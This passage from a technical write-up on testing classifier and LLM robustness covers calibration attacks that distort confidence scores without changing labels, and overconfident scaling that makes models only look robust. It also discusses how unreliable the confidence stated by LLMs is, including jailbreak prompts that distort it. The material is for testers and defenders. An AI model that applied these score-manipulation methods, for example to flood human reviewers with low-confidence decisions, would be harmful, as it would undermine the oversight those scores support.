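| DBPedia, original | 0.907 | 0.908 | 0.956 |
| DBPedia, with typos and wrong words | 0.807 | 0.805 | 0.818 |
| DBPedia, half of them attacked | 0.827 | 0.827 | 0.847 |

On the original AG News texts, sorting by confidence put the average error about 15% of the way down the list, or around place 1,130 of 7,600. Confidence scores alone did nearly as well as DuFP in most comparisons. Across all the text and image tests, they also matched or beat most of the more elaborate methods published by other groups.

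DuFP's advantage comes partly from errors the model makes with confidence. A text that causes such an error may be far from the decision boundary but unlike anything the model saw in training. DuFP compares the model's internal representation of the text with those of the training texts. It measures how strongly the nearby training texts support the runner-up class and how sparse the predicted class's training texts are near that representation. DuFP requires the training data and access to the model's internals, so a black-box tester can't use it.

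On three of the four image datasets, sorting by confidence found attacked images about as well as a random order, scoring between 0.496 and 0.516. It worked much better on attacked texts, probably because the two text attacks, TextFooler and PWWS, stop as soon as the predicted label changes, leaving the text just past the decision boundary, where confidence is still low. The text scores may be close to the maximum possible, since a perfect ordering of N texts with M errors scores 1 − M/(2N), which is only 0.775 when 45% of the texts are errors.

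### Attacks on the scores themselves

An attacker can also distort the scores and leave the labels alone. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) studied this for image classifiers in *Calibration Attacks*. Their underconfidence attack looks for a slightly altered image that minimises the margin,

P(predicted class) − max P(any other class),

without changing the label. An overconfidence attack does the reverse and pushes the predicted class towards 1. They also combined the two, lowering the confidence of right answers and raising that of wrong ones, and tried a version that moves each score to a random target.

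On a classifier that sorts images into 100 classes, the underconfidence attack cut average confidence from 0.916 to 0.465 with about 74 queries per image, while accuracy stayed at 88.1%. Expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.052 to 0.540.

The combined attack could in theory cause a much larger error. In the worst case for a classifier with accuracy q and K classes, every wrong answer would have a confidence of 1, and the wrong answers would contribute 1 − q to the error. Every right answer would have a confidence of 1/K, the lowest a winning class can have, and the right answers would contribute q(1 − 1/K). The total is 1 − q/K, or 0.99 for this classifier. The attack reached only 0.606, partly because the researchers limited the number of steps.

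These changes are also hard to detect. One detector of altered images was right 98% of the time against the ordinary version of the attack but 65.5% against the underconfidence version.

A spammer could use the same approach to overload the staff who review a filter's low-confidence decisions. A test that counted only label flips would report no failure. The experiments in *Calibration Attacks* use images, where an attacker can adjust every pixel slightly. The effect on text classifiers may be weaker because words allow only coarse changes. For LLMs, *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* reports that altered wording and jailbreak prompts, which try to override a model's instructions, can seriously distort the model's stated confidence.

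### Models that only look robust

Nobody has to attack the scores for them to mislead. Suppose that a developer multiplies the toy classifier's s by 20. Positive values stay positive and negative ones stay negative, so every label is the same as before. The probabilities are very different:

| Text | P(positive), original | P(positive), s × 20 |
|---|---|---|
| a clever and moving film | 0.900 | 1.000 |
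| a and moving film | 0.769 | 1.000 |
| a clever and film | 0.731 | 1.000 |
| a clever and **stirring** film | 0.668 | 1.000 |
| a **cunning** and **stirring** film | 0.332 | 0.000 |

A tester who sees three decimals, as in AORTA's output format, finds that deleting any word leaves the confidence at 1.000. Every word therefore has an importance of zero, so the greedy search takes the words in reading order. It tries "cunning", "touching", "stirring" and "picture" one at a time. None lowers the displayed score, so the search keeps none of them and stops after eight queries. The label-only search from the earlier example still finds "a cunning and stirring film" with the same five queries.

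Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) found the same effect in real classifiers and describe it in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. They changed the scores with a temperature T, which divides the model's raw output l for each class before the conversion to probabilities:

P(c | x; T) = exp(l_c / T) / Σᵢ exp(lᵢ / T).

Multiplying s by 20 is the same as setting the temperature T to 0.05. Raina and colleagues lowered the temperature of DeBERTa, a model similar to BERT, until its average confidence on short film reviews rose from 97.08% to 99.98%. They then ran four score-guided attacks. Every version of the model classified 89.0% of the unaltered reviews correctly.

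| Accuracy under attack | Normal model | Overconfident version | Overconfident version, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 17.8% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| PWWS | 20.4% | 59.3% | 20.5% |
| DeepWordBug | 20.1% | 65.6% | 21.6% |
| BAE | 31.4% | 37.7% | 31.4% |

TextFooler's success rate seemed to fall from 80% to 39%, although the model's decisions did not change. The effect was larger on AG News, where accuracy under TextFooler rose from 31.6% to 84.8%.

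To see why the attacks failed, Raina and colleagues compared how TextFooler ranked the words of each review on the two versions. The average rank correlation was only 0.29, where 1 would mean the same order, and they describe the signal as very noisy. Rounding is probably the main cause, because with two classes a change of temperature can't reorder the exact scores. If deleting "moving" lowers the score more than deleting "clever" at one temperature, it does at every temperature. But once the scores are close enough to 1, the computer stores many of them as the same number, and their order is lost.

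Developers can create this illusion by accident. DDi-AT, a training method intended to make models more robust, scales every training step to the same size, which made the model extremely overconfident. Its accuracy under TextFooler attacks appeared to be 56.5%, but fell to 18.4% after recalibration. The same scaling also made an ordinarily trained model overconfident.

The remedy is to correct the temperature before the attack. The tester takes some labelled texts and chooses the T that makes the correct labels most probable,

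T = argmin Σᵢ −log P(correct label of xᵢ | xᵢ; T),

then runs the attack on the rescaled scores and submits the resulting texts to the original model. Rescaling never changes a label, so any flip found this way is real. The method was less effective on a model with the opposite fault, whose scores Raina and colleagues had pushed to almost exactly 50%. There they had to choose T by running an attack at several temperatures and keeping the one at which it worked best.

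Reusing texts from an attack on a different model did not expose the illusion of robustness. On texts that TextFooler had prepared by attacking the normal model, the DDi-AT model's accuracy was 52.5%, far above the 18.4% found with recalibration.

Raising the temperature during training can also produce some genuine robustness, because it makes the model's raw outputs for the classes differ more. Training with T at 200 raised accuracy under TextFooler, measured after recalibration, from 18.8% to 26.8% and lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by one percentage point. TextFooler still succeeded on about 69% of the reviews that this model classified correctly.

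Recalibration requires the raw outputs, or probabilities with enough decimal places to calculate them. In the toy example, deleting "moving" leaves the probability about two billionths below 1. A tester could undo the multiplication if the software showed that difference instead of rounding the probability to "1.000".

### How far to trust a stated confidence

The scores that an LLM writes in its answer can also be poorly calibrated, which matters to anyone who reads them as probabilities. Poor calibration need not stop a search, because the scores can all be too high and still fall as the text gets closer to changing the model's label.

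Language models are generally poorly calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that models are overconfident on average, and more so on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 leading models, scoring answers by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than a calibrated random baseline.

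Wrong answers often come with high confidence. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six companies answered questions for which the evidence was buried in other material. Of their 167 wrong answers, 120 had a stated confidence above 80 out of 100. Only 15 had a confidence below 50, so a rule that sent low-confidence answers to a person would have caught few of the errors. Calibration differed between the companies' models. When OpenAI's model stated a confidence of 90 or more, its confidence averaged about 98, but it was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's model was close to calibrated on the version without buried evidence.

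Badly calibrated scores can still rank answers usefully. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chances of resolving each of 100 open conjectures in geometry. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, but it resolved 10.3%. Even so, a resolved problem more often than not had a higher estimate than an unresolved one. This is encouraging for score-guided testing, although ranking different problems is easier than detecting the effect of swapping in one synonym.

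A score that hardly moves is worse for a search. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply prompted for a percentage, whether they are right or wrong. For a tester, the effect is like multiplying s by 20 in the toy classifier, except that no temperature correction can recover the differences from the written number. Mistral 7B, one of the models in the AORTA experiments, is in this size range. AORTA prompts the model for a score for every class, which may help a little, but Xiao and colleagues don't report how widely the scores varied.

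The confidence a model states may also have little to do with what it has computed. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one direction in models' internal activations carried well-calibrated information about whether the answer was right. Stated confidence lay along another, almost perpendicular direction, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. The paper describes a way to steer stated confidence towards the internal estimate, but the method needs access to the model's internals.

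*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that confidence also varies with the response format and isn't a stable property of the model. It compared three ways of expressing confidence: a number from 0 to 100, a choice of five phrases, and an option to pass. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses two, a model should answer only when its estimated chance of being right is above two thirds. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier evaluations found no single best way to ask a model for its confidence.

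Token probabilities don't entirely avoid the problem. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) points out that when an answer has several tokens, the confidence score depends on how the researcher combines their probabilities. This should matter less for a one-word label.

Some evidence, however, suggests that confidence ratings can be fairly consistent across wordings. In *Look It Up* (2025), GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet rated their confidence on 100 questions under two similar wordings, and the ratings correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. That is enough to separate confident answers from doubtful ones, but one set of ratings still doesn't explain about a quarter of the variance in the other, and a search may have to act on differences of a few hundredths.

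A search that always uses the same prompt avoids most of these differences in wording, but AORTA alters the prompt along with the text. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), stated confidence was less stable when researchers reworded the request for confidence (0.913 on the paper's robustness measure) than when they reworded the prompt that asked for the answer (0.986). One rewording replaced "confidence" with "certainty", the kind of swap that a synonym search could make in AORTA's prompt. The score might then fall because the request had changed, and the search would treat the replaced word as important to the classification.

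Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that ABS changed more words and produced less fluent text on some combinations of model and dataset, especially with Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B. They attribute this to hallucination in smaller models, which leads to "unstable or incorrect confidence outputs" on adversarial test cases, but they don't say how often such outputs occurred. If the scores were unstable, some replacements that ABS kept may have had no real effect, which would explain the extra changes. A tester can estimate the instability by submitting the unaltered text ten or twenty times with the model's usual settings, then ignore any later fall in confidence smaller than the spread of those scores.

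### Running both kinds of search

A label-only search never uses the confidence scores, so bad scaling and odd wording can't mislead it in the same way. Running it alongside a score-guided search, with the same synonyms and the same limits on changes, gives four possible results for each text:

| Score-guided search | Label-only search | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | Failure | The model has a fault near this text |
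| Failure | None | The label-only search ran out of queries or had a poor start |
| None | Failure | The scores gave poor guidance, or the greedy search got stuck |
| None | None | The model may be robust here, or both searches missed a failure |

Texts in the second row should be common, since Ni and colleagues' search usually did much worse without scores. Many texts in the third row are a warning sign, and the tester should then look at the scores themselves. If nearly all of them are close to 1, or close to 1/K for K classes, the tester should recalibrate them next. If they vary normally, a wider search, such as a beam search, may do better.

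Raina and colleagues didn't run a label-only attack, but we can roughly estimate from their figures how visible the problem would have been to one. The overconfident model still classified 54.4% of the reviews correctly under TextFooler's attack, and recalibration reduced this to 17.8%. At least two thirds of the reviews that survived the original attack could therefore have been made to fail by changes that TextFooler's rules allow. In a random sample of fifty survivors, a tester could expect about 34 to have such a failure, so a label-only search that found only half of them would still turn up about 17.
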